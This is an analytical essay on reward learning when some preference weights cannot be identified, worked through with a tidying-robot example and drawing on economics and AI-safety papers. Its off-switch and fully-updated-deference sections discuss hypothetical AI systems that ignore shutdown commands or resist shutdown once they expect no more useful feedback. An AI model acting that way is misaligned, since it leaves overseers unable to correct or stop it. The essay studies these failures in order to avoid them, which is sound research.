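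However, $V = 0$ if the robot already knows $w_1$ and no available answer can change its posterior mean for $w_2$. Every option then has the same expected reward after any answer as it has now, so the two terms are equal. If asking has any downside, such as taking a second of the owner's time, the robot does better not to ask. It therefore stops asking about speed while it is still as uncertain about the neighbours as it was at the start.

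A question about noise is different. If the robot that gives $w_2 = 3$ a probability of 1/15 can spend up to 10 units of effort, acting now is worth 8. A question that reveals $w_2$ would let the robot spend all 10 units when the owner is indifferent and none when the owner cares, which is worth $\tfrac{14}{15} \times 10 \approx 9.33$, so the question is worth about 1.33. With 100 units available, it would be worth ten times as much, so robots with more at stake have more reason to ask.

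Less conclusive questions can be useful together even when each is worthless alone. The robot changes its plan only if its mean for $w_2$ rises above 1. For that, the probability that the owner cares must rise from 1/15 to more than 1/3, so the evidence must multiply the odds by more than 7. When two runs differ only by one unit of noise, the odds are multiplied by about 1.9 (0.95/0.5) each time the owner picks the quieter one. Three such picks fall just short, and four are enough. Four questions together are worth about 0.5, but the first alone is worth nothing, so a robot that valued questions one at a time would never ask it.

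Wide uncertainty also isn't enough to make a system ask for help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the best rule for when an AI agent should hand a decision to an expert. The agent should do so when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. These need not be the decisions it is most uncertain about.

### The off-switch game

The best-known argument that uncertainty about objectives makes a system safer is an argument about the value of information. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth $U$ to the human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but has only a belief about $U$. If the human allows the action exactly when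 $U \ge 0$, deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The inequality is strict whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, so a robot with this uncertainty prefers to leave its off switch working.

Neth repeats Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Asking is worth 18, because the user has a 60% chance of approving and would then gain 30 on average. If the range is instead −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant still has an incentive to ask, but only a small one.

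Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward may replace its uncertainty with the mean. They argue that the off switch breaks this assumption, because a press is evidence about what the human wants. If the tidying robot's owner reaches for the switch during a loud run, that gives the robot feedback about $w_2$, which the speed comparisons never did.

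How the robot responds depends on how reliable it thinks the human is. In Neth's version, the user's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, and asking is worth $40.5 - 41\varepsilon$. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because an assistant that defers has to do what the user says. An assistant that could overrule the answer would lose nothing by hearing it, but at $\varepsilon = 2\%$ it would book whatever the answer was.

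Sometimes a robot should discount what people tell it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves the results again for a robot that learns from preferences. If the human is fully rational, the robot always stays under supervision. If the human makes mistakes, it stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's utility. Representing that uncertainty isn't sufficient, and what else is needed depends partly on the prior.

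Suppose that an owner who cares about the neighbours presses the switch in 95% of loud runs. The robot that gives caring a prior probability of 1/15 will heed a press if it thinks indifferent owners press by accident in less than about 14% of runs. With a prior probability of 1/100, it heeds the press only if it thinks that figure is below about 2%. Neth concludes that the off-switch argument doesn't avoid the problem it was meant to solve. Deference was attractive because designers wouldn't have to write down the right reward function, but once signals can mislead, they have to write down a good prior, which is presumably just as hard.

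Even a perfectly competent human can be unable to correct a robot. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants, and it assumes that the person acts as if alone. At the critical moment, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape the person wants, but it is also one of two equally good moves for the other shape, an L, so seeing it can at most double the odds against the L. If the robot began with more than a 2/3 probability on the L, it builds the L whatever the person does. Their remedy is to change the robot's feedback model so that it expects people to choose their moves partly to inform it. In the class of games they study, the person can then convey any goal in one move, whatever the robot initially believed.

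Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a designer makes a mistake in the reward function. A safe action is worth 1. A risky one is worth 2 if an unknown parameter is 0, and −50 if it is 1, and the two values are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong. If so, the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, which is better than the safe action either way, so no instruction can change its choice and a shutdown command has no value to it. The error leads to disaster in 5% of cases, enough to make the robot worse than useless on average. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown command fixes the example, unless the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works.

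### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to this approach, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, concerns what an uncertain system does once it has finished learning. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports a written exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who worked on the off-switch game.

The off-switch argument compares acting now with deferring. Yudkowsky points out that the system may do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what it can from people by other means, and then acting on what it has learned. Once it expects no more useful evidence, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, and it maximises the mean of the utility functions it still considers possible. If it can foresee reaching that point, it already has a reason to resist shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention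 the same gap as a limitation of their model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information.

In an example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is uncertain only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour, and once they answer "red", it has no reason to consult them further.

Russell agrees that an AI that can learn nothing more could maximise the mean utility, but he argues that until then it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He thinks the paperclip example proves little, because an AI could become so certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave probability zero to everything else. And if the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one so close that maximising it gives them 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than without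 the AI's help.

Yudkowsky replies that the AI will stop investigating when gathering more information is no longer worthwhile, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that, with any prior and learning rule anyone now knows how to write down, its mean estimate at that point would be far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side but suggests that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

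An unidentified weight can cause this even without the zero prior that Russell describes. A robot can give positive density to every value of $w_2$, including the true one, and still act on a mean of 0.2 forever if nothing it observes depends on $w_2$. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty alone is not a safeguard, but this doesn't show that the problem is unavoidable. People complain about noise, and a robot that can hear complaints and interpret them correctly will not stay at 0.2. Russell's optimism is reasonable where such feedback exists, is worth obtaining, and reaches a robot with roughly the right feedback model.

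One reader of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the same subject, gives a similar diagnosis. Human irrationality is mostly harmless if the robot knows exactly what form it takes and has a broad enough prior, and the trouble comes from getting the feedback model or the prior wrong. The post itself examines what happens to the off-switch result when the game becomes more realistic:

- If the game lasts for many rounds, a robot that hears "shut off" may do nothing for one round and then propose something else. Allowing the human to answer "wait" fixes this.
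- If feedback is costly, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless.

According to the post, these failures are fairly mild. The robot usually pauses or looks for more information, and rarely goes ahead with the plan the human rejected. That is some comfort, but it depends on the robot treating the rejection as informative.

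### Omitted attributes

The worst results come from giving something no weight at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved an influential theorem about this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The robot's objective increases with each of some of these attributes and ignores the rest. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that objective until the score approaches the highest achievable value.

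If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute that its objective includes. That lowest value might be tolerable, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the result is disastrous. For every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level must form a closed and bounded set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If they do, then for any incomplete objective, the human's utility ends up below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns and each further increase in it takes at least as many resources as the last.

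Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values can sum to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and none can fall below 0. The four values then total 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The system's own score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

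The theorem applies most directly to robots that break Cromwell's rule by leaving a feature out. A robot with a prior mean of 0.2 at least gives noise some weight, though how much this helps depends on its options.

### When the loss stays small

Suppose the robot knows $w_1$ but acts on an estimate $\hat{w}_2$ of the other weight. Let $\hat{x}$ be the run it chooses and $x^*$ the run that is really best. By the robot's own estimate $\hat{x}$ is at least as good as $x^*$, so the shortfall can come only from the error in $w_2$:

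$$r(x^*) - r(\hat{x}) \;\le\; |w_2 - \hat{w}_2| \times |q(x^*) - q(\hat{x})|$$

The loss is therefore small if the estimate is close to the true weight, or if the chosen run and the best run create similar amounts of disturbance. With 10 units of effort, an estimate of 0.2 and a true weight of 3, the bound is 28 and the actual loss is 20.

**Limited optimisation.** A cap on effort limits how far apart the runs can be. If the robot can use only one unit, the owner loses 2 from its mistake. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several papers that discuss limiting optimisation power for similar reasons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. But it is hard to build a robot that leaves many things unchanged when nobody has listed them. They also show that a robot can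 keep improving matters if it wastes no resources, moves slowly, and regularly receives a new objective covering whatever currently matters most. This works because the human keeps supplying information, so it wouldn't help with a value the human gives no feedback on.

**Values that go together.** If the robot gets faster by planning better routes, and each unit of effort also spares the neighbours half a unit of disturbance, then extra effort is right for any positive $w_2$. An owner with $w_2 = 3$ gains 2.5 per unit of effort. The prior does no harm here, however wrong it is. But the robot may run out of better routes and turn to a louder motor, and then a wrong prior could do harm.

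**Curved trade-offs.** In the effort example every unit has the same effect, so the robot goes to an extreme. In the recommendation example, each further gain in revenue or engagement costs more of everything else, and even a poor estimate leads to a compromise. If the system gives diversity and well-being some weight instead of none, and revenue and engagement their correct weight of 1, it ends up here:

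| Weight on diversity and well-being | True total | Share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 16.6 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 19.0 | 95% |
| 0.9 | 19.97 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% |

An error of 10% in two of the weights reduces the total by about 0.1%, which supports Russell's claim that a near miss can be harmless. Concave rewards, in which each further unit of something is worth less, also moderate the loss but don't guarantee that it is small. If the value of extra speed in the effort example fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first ten units, the robot with an estimate of 0.2 would stop after 8 units, even if it had more. The owner with $w_2 = 3$ would still lose 19.2.

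A good prior may put the estimate close to the truth, but a small error in the reward can still cause a large error in the outcome. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can pass through a slightly unpleasant intermediate state to reach a goal with a large reward. A slightly wrong objective gives the intermediate state a twentieth of the goal's reward. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long unrewarded stretch afterwards, so under this objective it earns more on average by staying in the intermediate state for ever, and it never reaches the goal.

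A prior that is accurate for people in general can also be wrong about a robot's particular owner. If one owner in fifteen has $w_2 = 3$ and the rest have $w_2 = 0$, the robot with a mean of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, and its extra effort gains its owners 0.8 per unit on average. But of every fifteen owners, fourteen gain 1 per unit and one loses 2 per unit on every run.

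## Ways to bound or test the prior's part

No number of speed comparisons will show whether the robot's owner is among the one in fifteen for whom a prior mean of 0.2 works badly. But the designer can measure how much the robot's behaviour depends on the prior, choose actions that depend on it less, collect feedback about noise, or start from a prior with better support.

### Which beliefs came from the prior

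The simplest check is to list the quantities that a decision depends on and compare the prior with the posterior for each. If the robot's belief about $w_2$ has the same mean and variance after ten thousand comparisons as before, it would be misleading to say the robot learned that belief from the owner.

A belief that has moved is harder to interpret, because a prior that links the weights lets speed comparisons alone move the mean of $w_2$. The check still works when applied to the owner's departure from the assumed pattern ($w_2 - 0.5\,w_1$ in the earlier example), since speed comparisons don't change the robot's belief about that. But to find that combination, the analyst has to know which part of the parameter the data identify, which is easy with two weights and much harder in a neural network.

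Refitting under different priors needs less insight. For example, reversing the sign of the correlation reverses the estimate of $w_2$ but not that of $w_1$, so the estimate of $w_2$ came from the prior. But the result depends on which priors the designer tries. A designer who starts with independent weights and only doubles the width of the prior for $w_2$ will get a mean of 0 both times, and may wrongly conclude that the estimate is robust. For reward models, the closest equivalent is to train several base models on the same preferences, as Christian and colleagues did.

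One can also work backwards from a conclusion to the prior beliefs it requires. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2017), in *Uncertain Identification*, average over models that make different identifying assumptions. In a standard monetary model, they find that one can conclude that output falls after an unexpected monetary tightening only by giving a prior probability above 0.89 to the assumption that prices don't react at once.

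To do the same calculation for the robot, suppose $w_1 = 1$ and the manufacturer gives probability $\pi$ to the owner being indifferent to noise. Otherwise $w_2$ lies between 0 and 3, and the manufacturer has no view about where. The mean of $w_2$ could be anything from 0 to $3(1-\pi)$, and extra effort has a positive expected value throughout that range only if $\pi$ is above 2/3. A manufacturer may find it easier to judge whether more than two thirds of owners are indifferent than to defend a mean of exactly 0.2.

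### Keeping one prior and allowing many

Refitting explores only the priors that somebody thought to try. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, cover all of them at once. They keep a single prior for the identified part $\phi$, since the data will revise it, and allow every conditional prior for the rest that stays inside the identified set. Each of these priors gives a posterior. If $\ell(\phi)$ and $u(\phi)$ are the lowest and highest values of the unidentified quantity $\lambda$ that fit a given $\phi$, the posterior means fill the interval

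$$\Big[\;\mathbb{E}[\ell(\phi) \mid D],\;\; \mathbb{E}[u(\phi) \mid D]\;\Big]$$

The interval's ends come from conditional priors that put all their probability on the lowest or highest value. As data accumulate, the interval converges to the true identified set, or to the smallest interval containing it if the set has gaps.

For speed-only comparisons with $w_2$ between 0 and 3, the interval is 0 to 3. The interval is more useful when the feedback restricts $w_2$ without determining it. Suppose faster runs are always noisier by the same amount, so the owner's choices depend only on $w_1 - w_2$. The robot's posterior for this difference is a bell curve centred on −0.8 with standard deviation 0.1, and the designer is sure that both weights lie between 0 and 3. Then $w_2$ must exceed $w_1$ by about 0.8, so its posterior mean is between 0.8 and 3 whatever the conditional prior.

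The same method bounds probabilities. Under every prior in the class, the probability that $w_2$ is above 0.6 is at least 98%. The probability that $w_2$ is above 2 ranges from about 0 to 1 depending on the prior, so the comparisons don't determine whether it is.

Giacomini and Kitagawa also measure how much a single conditional prior contributes. They define a robust credible region as one that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, under every prior in the class. Here the smallest such interval runs from about 0.64 to 3. If a designer's preferred prior gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3, that prior has narrowed the range by about 75%.

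In Giacomini and Kitagawa's own application, to monetary policy, every 90% robust region included zero. When the only restrictions were on the signs of effects, the standard Bayesian results depended largely on the conditional prior. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that researchers have discovered the same thing in several other applications. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting robust results alongside single-prior results, not in place of them, so that readers can separate the data's contribution from the prior's.

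Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, avoid the conditional prior by putting a prior only on the probabilities of people's choices, which the data reveal. They then infer the identified set itself by finding, for each plausible set of choice probabilities, the parameter values that would produce it. The prior's influence then fades under conditions they verify for one flexible class of priors.

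Their approach also tests the feedback model, because sometimes no parameter value fits. In the earlier mixed comparisons, for example, a model with no noise feature can't match both of the owner's rates of picking the faster run. The identified set is then empty, and the posterior probability of an empty set approaches one as the data grow. The same defective model would pass the test if the comparisons were speed-only.

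### Decisions without a conditional prior

An interval doesn't say what to do when it contains both values for which effort is worthwhile and values for which it isn't. Economists have studied two rules for this situation. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, apply both to central banks. If $L(x, \phi, \lambda)$ is the loss from action $x$, the robust Bayes rule is

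$$\min_x\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lambda}\, L(x, \phi, \lambda) \;\Big|\; D\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ ranges over the identified set for $\phi$. The expectation uses the ordinary posterior for $\phi$, and only the unidentified part gets worst-case treatment. The regret version replaces the loss with the shortfall from the best action available for those parameter values.

For the robot, suppose $w_1 = 1$, $w_2$ could be anywhere from 0 to 3, and up to 10 units of extra effort are available. Using $e$ units changes the owner's reward by $e(1 - w_2)$.

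A robot using minimax makes no extra effort, because the worst case for any positive effort is an owner with $w_2 = 3$, who loses 2 per unit of effort.

**Minimax regret** picks the effort $e$ that makes the largest possible shortfall as small as it can be. An indifferent owner would have gained 10 from full effort, so using $e$ units falls short by $10 - e$. An owner with $w_2 = 3$ would have done best with no effort, so the shortfall is $2e$. The larger shortfall is smallest where the two are equal, at $e = 10/3$, so the robot uses about 3.3 units and no owner falls short by more than about 6.7.

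The robot with a prior mean of 0.2 uses all 10 units, which leaves the owner with $w_2 = 3$ worse off by 20. The regret and minimax rules both protect that owner better, but they can do worse on average. If one owner in fifteen has $w_2 = 3$ and the rest are indifferent, owners gain an average of 8 under full effort, 2.7 under the regret rule and nothing under the minimax rule.

Both rules also depend on the range, which the designer has to supply:

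| Highest value allowed for $w_2$ | Effort under minimax | Effort under minimax regret | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Speed comparisons can't favour one row over another. The designer has replaced a guess about the mean with a guess about the limit, and has assigned probability zero to everything beyond that limit, which violates Cromwell's rule. A generous limit comes closer to satisfying the rule but leaves the robot doing almost nothing. Doing nothing is at least safe here, because its result is known. If a slow run could also annoy someone for unknown reasons, the minimax rule wouldn't necessarily favour it.

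Kitagawa and Martinalli prefer regret because the ordinary worst case can depend on harms that no action affects. Suppose the owners who don't mind noise live beside a building site, and dust adds 25 to their loss whatever the robot does. Their loss is then $25 - e$, while the owner with $w_2 = 3$ still loses $2e$. Under the minimax rule, the robot now uses 8.3 units instead of none, although the dust has nothing to do with how it should tidy. The regret rule still gives 3.3.

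The regret rule isn't really free of a prior either. A Bayesian who put probability 2/3 on $w_2 = 0$ and 1/3 on $w_2 = 3$ could make the same choice as the robot, since the mean would be 1 and all levels of effort would look equally good. If each unit of effort gained 2 in speed instead of 1, the mean would have to be 2. The implied belief about the owner therefore changes with the job. That is acceptable in a rule for limiting losses, but it makes the belief useless as an estimate of what the owner values.

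Real robots would also be uncertain about $w_1$. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) surveys minimax-regret rules for choosing from finite samples when even perfect data wouldn't show whether an intervention helps or harms. The survey includes recent results by Yata.

Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, shows that designers who have some information about the unidentified part can contradict it by considering the worst case separately after each possible result. For example, a regulator expects a trial abroad to show an effect of either −2 or 2, with equal probability. The effect at home may differ from the trial's by up to 1, but she believes the difference is zero on average. Every prior she allows therefore gives the policy an expected effect of zero, and she approves it if ties go to approval. If she instead considers the worst case separately after each possible result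 of a perfectly accurate trial, she gets −3 after a result of −2 and 1 after a result of 2. These average −1, so she rejects the policy. But together the two worst cases imply that the home effect is always lower by 1, which contradicts her belief that the difference is zero on average.

Lim argues that worst cases should be taken separately for each dataset only if the set of priors has a structure that rules out this inconsistency. Giacomini and Kitagawa's full set has this structure, so the objection does not apply to the rules above, but it can apply if a designer adds a sensible restriction to the set.

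A compromise is to allow only conditional priors close to a preferred one, as Giacomini and colleagues do in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*. If the preferred prior gives $w_2 = 3$ a probability of 1/15 and $w_2 = 0$ the rest, full effort remains the best choice until the probability of $w_2 = 3$ reaches 1/3. A prior with that probability has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.31 from the preferred one. The designer still has to decide whether 0.31 is a lot, and again the feedback doesn't help with that decision.

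### Worst cases and averages over rewards

Researchers in reward learning have arrived at similar rules. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise most methods for picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set (the rewards that fit the feedback) and treating it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever minimises the worst-case loss over that set. The loss depends on what the reward will be used for, such as planning in a new environment or judging how much better one policy is than another.

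Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that purpose. It turns Skalse and colleagues' yes-or-no test for harmless ambiguity into a numerical measure. For the robot, the uninformativeness of speed comparisons is 6.7 if it is choosing up to 10 units of effort, about 67 if it has 100 units, and zero if it is choosing between runs that differ only in speed. New feedback can only shrink the feasible set, so uninformativeness never rises. If it is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

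When the aim is to output a reward, the robust choice may not fit the feedback. If the data show that a weight is either −3 or 3, the choice that minimises the largest error is 0. This is a sensible hedge, but the data rule it out as a description of anybody's values.

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli themselves criticise the worst-case approach. They say it can be too conservative and hard to compute. It also needs a limit on the rewards, because the feasible set is unbounded, and it is unclear how that limit affects the answer. They recommend planning with the average of the feasible rewards, or centroid.

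Averaging requires weights, and what counts as "equal weights" depends on how the designer represents the trade-off. Suppose again that $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2$ is between 0 and 3. If the designer spreads the weight evenly over $w_2$, the mean is 1.5 and the robot makes no extra effort. The designer could equally well use the angle whose tangent is $w_2/w_1$ and spread the weight evenly from 0 to about 72 degrees. The mean of $w_2$ is then 0.92, and the robot uses all 10 units.

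Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual prior, which puts equal weight on every reward between −1 and 1, makes some behaviours more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They construct a different set of rewards in which every policy the person might demonstrate gets the same volume. If the person is perfectly optimal, the resulting centroid gives 1 to the action the person took in each state they visited and 0 to the other actions there. For a noisily rational person, it rewards each action according to the logarithm of how often the person takes it.

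The first of these is essentially the reward in one of Mindermann and Armstrong's degenerate pairs, the one in which the person wants exactly what they do. In simulations on a grid with the directions of the arrow actions reversed, planning with the centroid roughly repeated the demonstrated actions. This is reasonable if the person cared about the actions themselves, but not if they moved right because they wanted something on the right.

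The correction also applies only to the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli note that the same weights may favour some policies over others in a new environment, which is where the centroid has to make a difference. They present the distribution as a mathematical tool and don't claim that people's rewards follow it. It seems a defensible default when nothing else is known, but it is a conditional prior.

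### Feedback that reaches the neglected value

New kinds of data can remove some of the ambiguity instead of managing it, and each kind removes a different part.

**Several environments.** With the sticking door, the owner's behaviour couldn't distinguish rewards of 4 for opening and −2 for sticking from the reverse. If someone oils the door so that it opens three times in four, and trying it is now worth 2.5, only the first pair fits. Villin and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they rotated through ten environments. But adding more flats won't reveal $w_2$ if none of them has neighbours.

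**Several experts.** Observing two people who share rewards but differ in patience can distinguish between rewards that one person's behaviour can't. In the earlier example with the kitchen and the dock, the owner's behaviour fits both rewards, but a more patient expert would go through the kitchen under the first and straight to the dock under the second. This depends on the experts sharing their rewards. If they don't, each new expert also adds a new set of unknown weights.

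**Anchors.** Comparisons show which of two answers people prefer, but not whether either is any good. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each answer a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, to represent disagreement among people. As in simpler models, comparisons leave the level and the overall scale of these numbers undetermined. The remedy is to ask also whether each answer exceeds two fixed thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two shares of "yes", then

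$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, suppose 84% of people say that answer A passes the first and 50% say that it passes the second. The mean and standard deviation for A are then both 1. For answer B, the shares are 69% and 50%, which gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Comparisons between A and B would split evenly, so they would not show that people disagree more about B.

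Anchors can also fix the constant that comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined, if "good enough" means the same for a medical question as for a recipe. But they identify scores only for the kinds of answers in the data. If every labelled run is equally noisy, $w_2$ adds the same amount to each of them and remains unknown. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the method improved results on four datasets, but the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models used as judges, so the scale they set partly reflects those systems' priors.

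**Response times.** Someone who picks an option 73% of the time may have a strong preference and choose hastily, or a weak preference and choose carefully. In a common psychological model, a person accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate $v$ and decides when the total reaches a threshold $a$ in either direction. In suitable units, the log-odds of the choice are $2av$ and the average time is $(a/v)\tanh(av)$. With a rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the person picks the option 73% of the time and takes 0.9 seconds on average. With a rate of 0.25 and a threshold of 2, the percentage is the same but the average time is 3.7 seconds. Timing therefore separates the strength of the evidence from the person's caution, but not reward from attention, because a large difference in reward that the person barely notices can give the same rate as a small one that they see clearly.

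**Designed comparisons.** The obvious remedy for the tidying robot is to show the owner runs that differ in noise. If each comparison is a close call and involves one unit of noise, 40 comparisons determine $w_2$ to within about 0.6 either way. That is enough to distinguish an indifferent owner from one with $w_2 = 3$, so the robot no longer needs a worst-case rule for either. The robot should also tell the owner that the neighbours are at home. Otherwise, the answers will again reveal only the product of the owner's concern and how likely the owner thinks it is that the neighbours are in.

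Of these methods, designed comparisons address the neglected weight most directly, and they often require few resources. But somebody has to realise that noise matters before they can vary it, and interpreting the answers still requires a correct feedback model.

### Priors learned from other people

A surviving prior might contain real information. A manufacturer could survey 150 owners about noise and find that 10 have $w_2 = 3$ and the rest are indifferent. A prior mean of 0.2 would then summarise evidence about people like the new owner. The survey doesn't need to be very precise. Full effort is the better choice on average as long as fewer than a third of owners care, and with 10 out of 150 the true share is probably between about 4% and 12%. If the manufacturer ignores this information, owners lose an average of more than 5 units each under the regret rule, and 8 under minimax.

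The same defence applies to priors from text. People have written a great deal about noisy neighbours, and it would be strange to make a system that has learned from that writing start from ignorance, especially since the two "ignorant" averages above led to opposite decisions.

The defence is right that such priors aren't arbitrary, but how well their conditional part has been tested depends on the other data. If the surveyed owners answered questions about both speed and noise, their answers can confirm or refute the assumed link between the two weights. If they answered only speed comparisons, the link remains untested no matter how many owners were surveyed.

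The evidence also has to come from people similar to those it is applied to. Suppose the 150 owners lived in detached houses, and half of owners in flats have $w_2 = 3$. Owners in flats would lose an average of 5 each under full effort and about 1.7 under the regret rule, and their speed comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

A learner that uses text also needs a feedback model of how people's values affect what they write. People complain about noise more often than they praise silence, and what they write about their neighbours may not match what they would give up for them.

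A prior can also express a considered judgement, for example that neighbours deserve quiet evenings whatever the owner thinks. This judgement may be a good reason to limit what the robot does, but it isn't evidence about the owner's preferences. If the manufacturer builds it into the prior for $w_2$, users may mistake it for something the robot learned from them. If the manufacturer instead published it as a separate rule, owners and neighbours could challenge it.
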